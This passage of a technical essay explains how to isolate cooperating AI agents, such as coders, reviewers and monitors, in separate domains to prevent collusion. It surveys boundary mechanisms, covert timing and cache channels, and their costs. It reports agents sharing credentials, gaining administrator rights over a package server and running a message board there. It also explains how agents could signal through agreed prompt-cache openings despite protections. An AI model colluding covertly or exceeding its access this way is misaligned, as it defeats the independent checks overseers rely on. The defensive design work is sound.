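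The scheduler that Bijon and colleagues built avoids this problem when it combines attributes, because it lets two machines share a host only if they are in the same group for every attribute. Adding an attribute can therefore only separate machines further. Two agents, however, are connected if they are in the same group for any resource, so adding a resource can join agents that were previously apart.

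The operator therefore needs a stronger condition, which is that no chain of shared resources joins a conflicting pair. To check this, the operator draws a second graph with a line between any two agents that share a resource. All the agents that can reach one another along these lines form a connected component, and no component may contain a conflicting pair. In the example, C1, C2, R1 and R2 form one component, which contains the conflicting pairs C1–R1 and C2–R2. A computer can check this quickly for thousands of agents, even though finding the smallest assignment may be hard.

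The simplest way to meet the condition is to choose one assignment and apply it to every resource. The operator can still divide some resources more finely, for example by giving R1 and R2 separate caches within one domain, but no resource may span two domains. If all six agents used a single model server with a shared prompt cache, the whole team would be in one component, and the operator would have to provide separate copies of the server or enforce a boundary within it.

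The operator should treat every line as two-way unless it has established that information can flow in only one direction. This applies even where one agent can only read the resource, because reading can also leave traces.

The Chinese Wall policy also has to deal with relays. In an example from Brewer and Nash, User-A works with Oil Company A and Bank A, while User-B works with Oil Company B and Bank A. Both obey the rule on reading, but if User-A copies Oil Company A's data into Bank A's files, User-B can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that a user may write to one company's files only if the user cannot read any other company's confidential files.

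This rule prevents the relay but severely restricts writing. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, pointed out that analysts who have read files from two companies can no longer write anything. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, relaxed the rule on writing and let the list of conflicts change over time, adding walls where information might flow indirectly. A similar rule for agents would give R2 all of C1's conflicts as soon as the two shared a cache. R2 would then conflict with R1, so the engineer in charge of the queue could not put the two reviewers together.

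Sandhu also argued that the rule on writing protects only against programs that leak data without their user's knowledge, since two analysts who want to exchange secrets can do so by telephone. For agents, the condition on chains covers both willing and unwitting relays, but only through resources the operator knows about and controls. Like the analysts' telephone, the public wiki where the OpenAI agents met was outside the operator's control.

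### Moving agents between domains

A relay can also form when assignments change over time. Suppose an operator uses {C1, R2}, {C2, R1}, {D} and {M} for every resource on Monday, and {C1, C2}, {R1, R2}, {D} and {M} on Tuesday. Both assignments meet the condition on chains, and no conflicting pair ever shares a domain. But C1 could give R2 a message on Monday, and R2 could save it in memory and pass it to R1 on Tuesday.

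A message can also stay behind when an agent leaves. If R1 moves to a machine that C1 used, it may find C1's files, cached packages or database records. The operator therefore has to consider both the memory an agent brings and what earlier agents left in its new domain.

Brewer and Nash describe the same difficulty with people. If an analyst falls ill, a manager may want another to take over a client, but must first check which companies' files the replacement has already read. A list of current permissions does not contain this information, so their system records every file each user has opened.

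An operator could keep a similar contact list for each agent and each domain. The list would name every agent whose messages might have reached that agent or domain since its last reset. When agents share a domain, their lists merge. Before moving an agent, the operator checks two things:

- Nobody on the agent's contact list conflicts with an agent already in the new domain.
- Nobody on the new domain's contact list conflicts with the agent that is moving.

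In the example, R2's list includes C1 after Monday. C1 conflicts with R1, so R2 may not join R1 on Tuesday.

Contact lists only grow, so moves become harder as agents mix. Capozucca and colleagues emphasise that the Chinese Wall policy similarly restricts users by removing write permission. A user who can read and write one company's files can no longer change them after opening files from another company in a different class. The equivalent for agents would be to let R2 read but not write in its new domain. This would stop it from leaving files for R1, but not from signalling through what it reads.

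Rules that protect secrets can also be too lenient to protect independence. Capozucca and colleagues found the original policy ambiguous about users who have not yet read anything, and disagreed among themselves about its meaning. Under the more permissive interpretation, such users may write anywhere because they have no confidential data to leak. A newly started coding agent has no secrets either, but it could still leave a mark to signal its reviewer to approve the code.

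Starting again with a new agent and empty storage is more reliable. Sandhu suggested a similar approach for analysts, in which one person may work for both a bank and an oil company as long as each program that person runs can use only one company's files. The analyst still remembers both clients, whereas a new run of a model begins with only its training and what the operator gives it. Replacing the agent without clearing the storage is not enough. OpenAI's agents used key material that agents running a different model had left on the package server.

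A complete reset also discards useful knowledge of the project. The operator could ask the old agent to write a summary for its replacement, but the summary could contain a hidden message. It is safer to rebuild the new agent's knowledge from the project's original files, leaving out anything written by an agent that conflicts with the new one, unless the new agent already has access to that material through a permitted channel.

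If the operator decides halfway through a project that C1 and C2 must be independent, moving C2 to another domain stops further exchanges but does not erase earlier ones. C2 would also have to restart its work without the notes and files it had shared with C1.

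## How boundaries between domains are enforced

Assigning agents to separate domains isolates them only if some mechanism stops agents in one domain from affecting agents in another. Separate logins can keep two agents out of each other's files, but the agents may still run on the same processor and slow each other down. With stronger boundaries, the domains share fewer resources.

Every boundary depends on components that the operator has to trust. Many boundaries rely on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what each program may do. Virtual machines rely on the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several. An agent that takes over such a component can remove the boundary.

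| Boundary | What each domain has to itself | What the operator must trust | Main channels that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials and storage | Logins, files and databases | The access checks in every service | Shared queues, the kernel and all hardware |
| Containers and network rules | Its own view of files, programs and network | The host's kernel and the network rules | Kernel locks and tables, and all hardware |
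| Virtual machines | Its own kernel | The hypervisor | Processor caches, memory, disks and GPUs |
| Confidential virtual machines | Memory that the host cannot read | The processor's maker and the software inside | Mostly the same as for virtual machines |
| Partitioned processors | Part of each large cache, and a cleared core at each switch | The kernel and the processor's clearing instructions | The connection to main memory, and hidden processor state |
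| Dedicated machines | Processors, memory and GPUs | Network equipment and common services | Network delays and common services |
| Physically separate networks | Cables, switches and services | The people and equipment that move data across | Carried media, power lines, radio and sound |

Operators usually need several enforcement methods at once. For example, a domain with its own machines still needs its own credentials for any network service it contacts.

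### Separate credentials and storage

The cheapest boundary gives each domain its own logins, databases, caches and temporary files. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance for financial firms from an open-source foundation, also recommends separate encryption keys and a table of which agents may contact which others. Most of the boundaries it recommends are between types of agent. They would separate coders from reviewers, but the coders C1 and C2 would still share a database even if the operator wanted them to work independently.

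An agent that holds a credential can share it, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a way to keep the credential outside the agent's virtual machine, which contains only a placeholder. A program outside the virtual machine, called a proxy, relays the agent's traffic and replaces the placeholder with the real credential in one header of requests to approved addresses. In traffic it can read, the proxy blocks the placeholder and the credential anywhere else, and it removes the credential from replies.

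This boundary is only as reliable as the checks in each service. It also doesn't stop agents from communicating through shared processors or queues, because an agent can delay another agent without needing any permission.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of a machine's files, running programs and network. Network rules limit which addresses the program can contact. Containers need little memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each agent's container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak. Running 512 of them took 5% of a server's 2 TB of memory.

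All containers on a machine share its kernel, so a bug in the kernel can expose all of them. They also share the kernel's locks and internal tables, which agents could use to signal each other. The tool gVisor reduces the exposure by handling a container's requests in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, but *Tracekit Box* notes that this adds measurable overhead.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that a malicious agent would have to break out of the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. Firecracker runs stripped-down virtual machines called microVMs and starts each one in at most a few hundred milliseconds. According to *Tide* (2026), commercial agent platforms give each agent its own microVM because a container is too weak a boundary between customers.

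These comparisons are about agents that try to break into something, but two agents can signal to each other without breaking in. Separate virtual machines don't share a guest kernel, but they still run on the same host hardware. Alam and Sethi signalled between virtual machines by varying the load, and Zhang and colleagues detected a neighbour's GPU traffic from inside a virtual machine.

### Confidential virtual machines and Omega

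A confidential virtual machine keeps its memory encrypted so that the hypervisor and the company that owns the computer cannot read it. This matters most to operators who rent their machines. It adds less isolation between two agents run by the same operator. An agent that took over the host could not read the other's memory, but the two would still compete for the processor's caches.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine (VM). Giving each agent its own confidential VM would be slow, because each VM takes about 18 seconds to start, and would limit a host with AMD's hardware to about 500 agents.

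Inside the virtual machine, Omega uses three of the processor's privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level and checks the other software as it starts. The platform that manages the agents runs at the next level, and the agents and the model service run at the lowest. Each agent has its own memory but no direct access to the network or disks. To contact a tool or another agent, it must send the platform a request, which the platform checks against a written policy.

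Bodea and colleagues compared Omega with three simpler arrangements on a server with an NVIDIA H100 GPU:

| One per agent | Time to start | Memory compared with Omega | Omega's time per agent turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | About 0.03 s | 1.54 GiB less in total | 36% longer |
| Virtual machine | About 6.5 s | 5.7 times as much | 7% longer |
| Confidential virtual machine | About 18 s | 10.6 times as much | 5–20% shorter |

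An agent in Omega started in about 0.1 seconds. Its turns took longer than those in containers and ordinary virtual machines, partly because Omega used the GPU's confidential mode and the others did not.

Bodea and colleagues measured the overhead of packing agents together, but only estimated the overhead of separating them from the platform, because the prototype did not include the privilege levels. They timed a round trip between levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and counted how many round trips an agent would need. They estimated that these would add at most 0.03% to the total time.

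Omega also does not defend against side channels. Agents in one application store their long-term memory in the same log, and the model service batches requests from several agents together. If C1 and R1 belonged to the same application, they would share both a data store and a queue. To keep them independent, an operator would need at least a separate copy of Omega for each domain.

### Time protection on a shared processor

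When two domains take turns on a processor, the first leaves traces in the processor's caches that the second can detect by timing its own work. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) argues that operating systems should prevent this as routinely as they keep programs out of each other's memory. Ge and colleagues built their method into seL4, a small kernel. Earlier researchers had proved seL4 free of storage channels in the state it manages, but their proofs did not cover timing.

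The method divides the large caches between domains. A cache consists of many sets, each with room for a few pieces of data, and an item's address in memory determines which set it can use. The kernel hands out memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB. Pages that compete for the same sets have the same "colour". If the kernel gives two domains pages of different colours, neither can push the other's data out of the cache. Cache colouring has no connection with graph colouring, which decides which agents belong together. The number of cache colours is

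colours = cache size / (ways × page size)

where "ways" is the number of places in each set. The second-level cache of the Intel processor that Ge and colleagues tested has 256 KiB and 8 ways, which gives 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. Its first-level data cache has 32 KiB and 8 ways, so it has only one colour and the kernel cannot divide it.

The kernel therefore clears the first-level caches whenever it switches domains. It also clears the core's record of recent address translations and its branch predictor, which guesses what a program will do next.

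Dividing and clearing caches still leaves three channels, which need measures of their own:

- **The kernel's own code and data.** Ge and colleagues first gave two domains different colours but a single kernel. The sender made different requests to the kernel, and the receiver detected which parts of the cache the kernel had used. This carried 395 bits per second. Giving each domain its own copy of the kernel cut the leak from 0.79 bits per signal to 0.0006.
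- **The time needed for clearing.** The processor must save any changed data before it clears a cache, so a sender can lengthen the switch by changing more data. The kernel prevents this by always waiting until a fixed time has passed.
- **Interrupts.** A sender can set a timer to go off during the receiver's turn and interrupt it. The kernel holds back interrupts that belong to other domains until their own turn.

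The copies of the kernel still share a few data structures, such as the lists of programs waiting to run. The kernel reads all the shared data at each switch between domains, so that the time it takes to access this data does not depend on what the previous domain did.

### What time protection left open

Ge and colleagues tested the method on an Intel Core i7-4700 and an Arm Cortex-A9. They measured each channel in thousandths of a bit per signal. To allow for noise, they randomly shuffled the received values among the signals 100 times and calculated the highest reading that chance would normally produce. A reading above that limit is evidence of a leak.

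| Channel | Unprotected | Protected | Limit for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intel, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Arm, first-level data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Only the second-level cache on the Intel processor still had a sizeable leak. Ge and colleagues attribute the leak to the prefetcher, which loads data that a program seems likely to need next. Switching the prefetcher off reduced the reading to 6.4, still above the 4.1 limit for results that could be due to chance. Neither Arm reading is evidence of a leak, but the test for the first-level cache was too noisy to rule out a leak of 0.03 bits per signal.

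Even small leaks like these add up over time. If two domains alternate in turns of 10 milliseconds, a sender can signal every 20 milliseconds. At 0.05 bits per signal, the Intel leak would carry about 2.5 bits per second. Ge and colleagues treat anything below 0.001 bits per signal as closed or negligible. At the same signaling rate, a channel just under that level could still carry about 4,300 bits a day.

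The method takes little time. Switching domains took about 30 microseconds on either processor, compared with 271 on the Intel and 414 on the Arm when the kernel cleared every cache. With the fixed waiting time, a switch took about 60 microseconds, or 0.6% of a 10-millisecond turn. When a set of standard programs was limited to half the cache, most ran less than 2% slower on the Intel and less than 1% slower on the Arm, although the worst case on the Arm was 6.5%. Some programs ran faster when they shared a core with an attacker, because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache. Passing messages between programs became up to 15% slower on the Arm but hardly changed on the Intel.

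Processors with better clearing instructions could enforce boundaries between domains more fully. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) reports full protection of the OpenC910, a more complex processor core, with a 1.0% loss of performance. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) presents a method for proving that time protection works if the hardware meets stated requirements. The method covers only a single core that runs one program at a time, and it had not yet been connected to seL4's main proofs.

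Time protection cannot stop domains running at the same time on different cores from signalling through their shared connection to main memory. Ge and colleagues thought this was probably impossible to prevent on the hardware of the time. An operator who wants to block covert channels must therefore let only one domain run on the machine at a time. If the processor can run two programs at once on a single core, the operator must also turn that feature off or use it only for programs from the same domain. Time protection does not cover GPUs, and programs in separate NVIDIA GPU partitions can still signal to each other through shared counters and the board's power use.

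### Dedicated machines and Guillotine

Giving each domain its own machines removes every channel between domains inside a machine, so the domains can run at the same time. Agents in different domains may still affect one another through network switches, common services, and anything left on a machine that is reassigned from one domain to another.

The software that guards an agent often runs on the same processor as the agent, so the agent can learn about it from timing. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a computer with separate processor cores for the AI model and for the hypervisor that guards it. Each group of cores has its own memory, and the model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. To use a network, disk or GPU, the model writes a request in a small area of memory that both groups can reach. A hypervisor core examines the request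 and carries it out if it is acceptable. The hypervisor can also pause the model, inspect its memory and clear its caches.

Guillotine would refuse connections from other Guillotine systems, so that models could not work together to improve themselves. It has six levels of isolation, from normal use to physical destruction of the hardware. Any three of its seven administrators can move a model to a stricter level, but five must agree to relax the restrictions.

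Mickens and colleagues present Guillotine as a design and report no prototype or measurements. The design requires processors with special hardware. If one hypervisor core handled requests from two models, the models would share its queue, so conflicting agents would still need separate Guillotine machines.

### Physically separate networks

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out what a facility would need to protect advanced AI models from the most capable state attackers. The document is a first draft, from a task force that consulted security staff at AI companies, and it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Its main requirements include:

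- **No outside connections.** The network has no link to any external network. Traffic between its sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers.
- **Enclaves for the models.** Systems that can read a protected model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, sit in separate subnetworks that run only tested and signed code. Each enclave occupies one site and has no direct network connection to another.
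- **A physical limit on outgoing data.** Hardware restricts how fast data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted storage devices.
- **Screening of incoming data.** Outside data wait in a physically separate staging area until automated checks clear them. People review material that the checks flag.
- **Controlled rooms.** Shielding blocks radio signals, wireless devices are forbidden, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

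The draft allows AI models to run experiments outside the enclaves, in confined physical or virtual machines. It treats misaligned models, which may try to sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against them to later versions. An operator would still have to decide which agents may share a confined machine.

The limit on outgoing data protects model weights because they are very large. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety institute MIRI, calculates that copying a 70-billion-parameter model at 5,000 bits per second would take over three years. Sending a one-bit verdict at the same speed would take 0.2 milliseconds, so a facility that protects its weights very well may do nothing to keep a reviewer independent.

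Physical channels remain even after every network cable is cut. MIRI's survey covers a different problem, inspecting a data centre whose owner may be hiding equipment, and many of its examples need special hardware that an agent could not install by itself. In others, the sender needs only software and ordinary components. One experiment sent 1,000 bits per second over power lines by varying a processor's power use. Another used ordinary memory chips to transmit 100,000 bits per second through a 15 cm concrete wall. The recipient would still need a way to pick up the signal.

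The capacity of such a channel depends on its range of frequencies, B, and on the strength of the signal, S, relative to the noise, N:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

To keep a channel with a bandwidth of one billion hertz below 1,000 bits per second, the defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some metal enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion. MIRI suggests combining cheaper enclosures with jamming, sensors and surprise inspections, and estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% of what the computers cost. The estimate is based on three weeks of research and assumes that a leak of a few thousand bits per second is acceptable, but that is far too much between agents that are supposed to check each other.

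### Services that several domains need

Domains with their own machines may still get software from the same package mirror, write to the same log and wait for the same scheduler. The best way to divide each of these services depends on which way information has to flow.

Domains only need to receive packages, so the operator can download and check them in advance, then give each domain its own read-only copy. If all domains shared one read-only copy, agents could still signal to each other by affecting which packages load quickly. Requests for missing packages can also carry signals. If C1 asks for an obscure package and the operator adds it to every copy, R1 can watch for its arrival, so the operator should add it only to the copy in C1's domain.

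Logs only need to flow out, so they can be sent over a one-way link, such as an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. M can then read the other agents' logs without its activity affecting them. An ordinary network connection would not provide this isolation, because it returns acknowledgements whose delays could show how busy the log is. Without acknowledgements, the sender has to accept some losses or send each entry more than once. The link does not protect M from messages hidden in the logs, because the logs are a permitted channel.

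A scheduler receives job requests from each domain and sends back start times, so information flows both ways. The safest solution is to give each domain its own scheduler and machines. If domains must share machines, they should take turns on a timetable that does not depend on demand. Any time a domain doesn't use must stay unused, because other domains could detect the gap if they were given that time.

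A flaw in a service that every domain uses can undo even a careful assignment of agents to domains. Suppose the six-agent team has three domains on separate machines, but all of them use one package server. If C1 gains administrator rights over the server, as OpenAI's agents did, it can leave files for any other agent and may be able to let the others leave files too. All nine conflicting pairs could then communicate.

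The more services that domains share, the greater the risk that one has a flaw an agent could use to reach another domain. If each of ten shared services had an independent 2% chance of such a flaw, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If each domain has its own copy of a service, the copies will have the same bugs, but an agent that breaks into its domain's copy reaches only that domain. This protection fails if the copies share an administrator login or a server that installs their updates.

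### Testing a boundary before and during use

Before putting agents behind a boundary, the operator should measure the residual capacity on the hardware and software that the agents will use. This matters because Ge and colleagues found that the same method left a clear leak on one processor and no detectable leak on the other. Their shuffling test would suit this purpose, although a clean result cannot prove that there is no leak.

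The operator also has to check the boundary's controls. The SL5 draft calls for tests in which staff try to get data out of the facility. It also requires organisations to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned software. FINOS recommends regular attempts to break through the boundaries between agents.

Large deployments may have too many machines to test them all. MIRI gives a formula for inspecting a random sample:

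chance of finding a fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of machines with the fault and n is the number inspected. This assumes an inspection always finds the fault when present. If 5% of machines have the wrong settings, inspecting 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

While the boundary is in use, the operator can check its software by remote attestation. The hardware records which software has started and signs the record, and another computer compares it with the approved version. In Omega, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, though the system can reuse many of the results. Attestation can reveal changes to the software, but approved software may still contain a flaw. The operator should therefore repeat the signalling tests after every update, and from time to time while real agents are running.

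The operator also needs a plan for a failed check. In the Guillotine design, the hypervisor cores and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and the system powers down if these stop. A less drastic rule may be enough for a software team. If a test finds a channel between C1 and R1, the operator can stop both agents and have a new reviewer, in a clean domain, repeat every review done since the last test that found no channel.

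## What partitioning costs

Enforcing a boundary can add little overhead. Time protection, for instance, slowed most of the programs that Ge and colleagues ran on an Intel processor by less than 2%. Dividing a deployment usually adds more, because domains that share nothing each need their own machines, models and services. The operator pays for idle capacity, duplicate copies and extra administration. Smaller processing batches and lost cache reuse also reduce efficiency, and the agents lose chances to help each other.

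### Idle capacity

Suppose a deployment has n agents and each machine can run m of them. If all the agents share one pool of machines, the operator needs

pooled machines = ⌈n / m⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With k domains, the operator has to round up separately for each one:

partitioned machines = ⌈n₁ / m⌉ + ⌈n₂ / m⌉ + … + ⌈nₖ / m⌉

If each machine can hold two agents, the pooled six-agent team needs three machines. The three-domain assignment needs four, with one for {C1, C2}, two for {R1, R2, D} and one for {M}. That is a third more machines, and two of the eight places are empty.

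Rounding up wastes less than one machine per domain, so k domains never need more than k − 1 extra machines, however many agents they hold. The waste is therefore small with a few large domains but can be large with many small ones. The next table shows this for a hundred copies of the team, with eight agents per machine and no conflicts between teams.

| Arrangement of 600 agents | Domains | Machines |
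|---|---|---|
| One pool | 1 | 75 |
| All coders, all reviewers and release agents, all monitors | 3 | 76 |
| Three domains for each team | 300 | 300 |
| One domain per agent | 600 | 600 |

The drawback of the cheap arrangement is that 300 agents share one domain. The operator's list includes no conflicts among them, but they could still build a message board like the one on OpenAI's package server.

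The formula assumes that every agent needs a fixed amount of capacity. In practice demand varies, and each domain needs spare capacity for busy periods. If the agents' demands vary independently, the spare capacity a group needs grows roughly with the square root of its size. Splitting the agents into k equal domains then multiplies the total spare capacity by √k, which is about 1.7 for three domains and 10 for a hundred.

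Dividing agents by role can be worse than that, because coders and reviewers often take turns. While C1 writes code, R1 has nothing to review, so a pooled machine could serve both. With separate machines, one may stand idle much of the time.

An operator who forbids domains to share a GPU gives up the savings from pooling, which can be large when demand is uneven. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets several language models share GPUs. With it, Alibaba needed 213 GPUs instead of 1,192 during a test lasting several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*. This is Alibaba's own figure for a marketplace of many models, so a team of agents that all use one busy model would probably gain much less from pooling.

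### Duplicate models and smaller batches

The number of agents that fit on a machine differs from one resource to another. A small virtual machine may have room for two agents' tools, while a model server can handle many agents at once. For a model server, *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026) gives the formula

requests that fit = ⌊(u × G − W) / K⌋

where G is the GPU memory, u is the share of it that the software may use, W is the size of the model's weights, and K is the memory for one request's keys and values. The brackets here mean rounding down. Every domain with its own model server has to store W again.

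*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on two GPUs with 188 GB of memory between them. The weights took 131.5 GB, leaving about 56.6 GB for requests. An agent working with 16,384 tokens of text needs about 5.4 GB for its keys and values, so ten such agents fit. The six-agent team could therefore share one copy of the model on two GPUs, while three domains would need three copies on six GPUs. Partitioning would triple the cost of serving the model, though it adds a third to the cost of the agents' own machines.

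An operator can sometimes recover part of the capacity lost to partitioning by configuring each server for the requests its domain sends. Servers often reserve memory for the longest request anyone might send, and *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing* calculates that the same GPU memory can hold 16 requests of up to 64,000 tokens or 128 of up to 8,000. If the release agent reads only short reports, a server dedicated to it can have a lower length limit.

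Smaller domains also make poorer use of each GPU. To produce a token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve every request in the batch that it is processing. If reading the weights takes w milliseconds and each of b requests adds r, then

GPU time per token = w / b + r

Suppose w is 20 milliseconds and r is 1 millisecond. A batch of six requests takes 26 milliseconds to give each agent one token. Splitting the requests across three domains creates batches of two, three and one, which take 22, 23 and 21 milliseconds. Each agent gets its token slightly sooner, but the total GPU time rises to 66 milliseconds, about two and a half times as much. With 120 agents in three equal domains, the total rises by only 29%, from 140 to 180 milliseconds. These times are invented, and real ones depend on the model, the GPU and the length of the requests.

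### Lost cache reuse

Separate caches stop domains from reusing each other's stored keys and values, so each domain has to process a common opening for itself. If N requests begin with the same text, k domains use it, and nothing is discarded in between, the share of requests that benefit is

share reused = (N − k) / N

When 600 requests begin with the same text, the first request to reach each cache has to process that text, and later ones can reuse the result. With one shared cache, 599 requests can reuse it. Splitting the requests among three caches reduces that number to 597, and splitting them among 500 reduces it to 100.

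Most published measurements are closer to the case of 500 caches, because each user gets a separate one. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) simulated 500 users sending public prompts. On a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, separate caches raised the median wait for the first token by 44–46%. In another test, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the server with separate caches completed at most about 14 requests a second. When requests arrived at 24 a second, a server with a shared cache completed about 1.6 times as many.

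These figures probably overstate the loss for an operator with a few large domains. The loss also depends on how the agents' prompts begin. If coders and reviewers start with different instructions, a common cache could reuse almost nothing between them, so little is lost by putting them in separate domains. The loss is greater when every agent's prompt begins with the same long description of the project.

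### Selective key-value cache sharing

Several research groups have tried to keep most of the benefit of a shared cache by separating only the risky entries. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeKV, a system for services with many customers. SafeKV keeps one index of stored keys and values and labels each block private or shareable. Any customer's request can reuse a shareable block, but only the customer who created a private block can reuse it.

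Every new block starts as private. A series of checks then looks for personal information in the text, while the server carries on answering requests:

1. Fixed rules search for patterns such as email addresses and identity numbers.
2. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, looks for information that the rules miss, such as an address spelled out in words.
3. If the small model is unsure, the main model reads the text again together with the recent conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests got this far.

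Blocks that pass become shareable. A monitor then compares how many different customers use a block with its total number of uses, and makes the block private again if the pattern suggests someone is probing it. Chu and colleagues describe the trigger inconsistently, as an unusually high ratio in one place and a persistently low one in another.

The SafeKV evaluation used six models, including Phi-4, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1, on a server with eight H20 GPUs. The performance tests used three workloads: short single questions, long chats with personal information inserted, and requests that began with the same system prompt of about 8,192 tokens. The evaluation compared SafeKV with full cache sharing, a separate cache for each user, and sharing only the system prompt.

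The single questions offered little to reuse, so all the methods performed about equally. The differences were largest in the long chats:

| Model | Extra wait for the first token, separate caches | Extra wait, SafeKV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 50.41% | 11.74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 118% | 34.28% |

Both columns are relative to full sharing. Compared with separate caches, SafeKV cut the wait by about 26% on the Qwen model and 38% on DeepSeek-R1. When requests arrived at 16 a second, it processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches did. Chu and colleagues also plot the throughput of full sharing, but they do not quantify the gap. With the common system prompt, SafeKV was slightly slower than the method that shared only that prompt.

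In the security tests, an attacker tried to tell from response times whether a sensitive text was in the cache. SafeKV prevented a reliable answer in over 94% of the test periods on average. *From Models to Services* (2026) cautions that this protection depends on the detector, which nobody has tested against attackers who adapt to it. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) adds that the published results do not show how reliable the remaining signal is under different server loads.

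Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV from its published description, since its code was not public, and found higher overhead. Running the small detection model on the same GPU as a 13-billion-parameter Llama model left less room for the cache. The detector's checks took an average of 2.6 seconds, compared with the eighth of a second or so that Chu and colleagues had measured, and some blocks were removed from the cache before the checks had cleared them. SafeKV performed much better when the detector had its own GPU.

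### Eavesdroppers and cooperating agents

SafeKV is designed to stop an eavesdropper from discovering what another customer wrote. Cooperating agents don't have to guess a prompt, because they can agree on one in advance. C1 and R1 could choose a harmless opening, such as a paragraph about gardening. SafeKV would detect nothing personal in it and make it shareable, so it could still carry a signal from C1 to R1.

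The newer systems have the same limitation. CacheSolidarity, built by Pennas and colleagues, records who first created each block, regardless of the text's content. When a second user reuses a block, the system flags it, and afterwards only the owner may reuse what follows. The second user's request still gets the fast response. An eavesdropper would have to guess a secret correctly on the first attempt, which was possible for an average of 3.24% of prompts in real datasets, but agents that had agreed on the text would succeed every time.

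Pennas and colleagues found that CacheSolidarity, with its protection always on, achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% less waiting than separate caches. An operator can also have it switch protection off when the server is so busy that cached and fresh prompts take about equally long. That may be reasonable against an eavesdropper, but two cooperating agents can repeat a faint signal until it gets through.

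Mirage keeps the cache shared but delays some replies. It detects users who try many continuations of a sensitive opening, as an eavesdropper must to find an unknown secret. It then delays every reply to prompts with that opening, so that cached prompts appear as slow as uncached ones. It reduced the success rates of three known attacks to 0.4% or less while adding at most 1.5% to the median wait for public prompts. But it never delays openings that it classes as public, so cooperating agents could communicate through those.

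*Governing the KV Cache* separates cache entries by including a secret value for each customer in the label under which the server stores them. In a simulation, adding this value only from the point where prompts diverge kept an estimated 93% of the caching benefit. The aim is again to protect one customer's text from other customers.

It is safer for conflicting agents to share only text that no agent can add to the cache or remove from it. An operator could process its own fixed instructions in advance and keep the results permanently loaded on each domain's server. An ordinary cache discards text that nobody has used for a while, so if the instructions were not permanently loaded, one agent could signal to another by causing them to be cached again. Everything the agents write would stay in their own domain's cache. This is close to what Pennas and colleagues recommend when leakage is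 unacceptable, since they regard full isolation as the only reliable method.

### Administration

Each domain needs its own accounts, package server, logs and updates, and the operator has to keep all the copies working and test the boundary between each pair of domains. With k domains there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so three domains have three boundaries and ten have 45.

Renting models can reduce this work if the supplier's divisions match the operator's domains. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI separates prompt caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace and Google's Vertex AI by project. An operator could give each domain its own workspace at Anthropic but would need several organisations at OpenAI. The serving program vLLM does not separate its cache by default, but an operator could assign each domain a salt, an extra value sent with each request, so that vLLM reuses cache entries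 only between requests with the same salt. None of these settings separates the queues or the GPUs behind the cache.

### Lost cooperation

Agents in different domains cannot learn from each other's discoveries unless the operator passes them on. If C1 spends an hour working out why the tests keep failing, C2 can read its notes while they share a domain, but may have to repeat the work if the operator separates them. The loss can be considerable, since OpenAI's agents got further together than one probably could have alone.

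*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* identifies shared memory and permanent chat channels as features that make collusion easier. It proposes limiting agents to messages that the task requires and filtering free-form text, rather than cutting off communication. It also suggests having agents act without seeing each other's current actions, as bidders do in a sealed auction. The aim is to preserve the cooperation that the task needs, but the operator has to know beforehand which messages the task will require. For example, a reviewer that can only answer "approve" or "reject" could not report an unrelated bug.

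Losing some contact between agents is useful because it prevents one agent's mistake from spreading. C2's wasted hour might lead it to a better explanation of the failing tests. To learn whether this benefit outweighs the harm, an operator could give the same tasks to a pooled team and a partitioned one, and compare the cost, the time taken, the tasks completed and the flaws missed. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a working deployment of agents. The measurements of caches and processors each cover only part of the overhead, and adding them up could count the same delay twice.

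### Choosing which pairs to separate first

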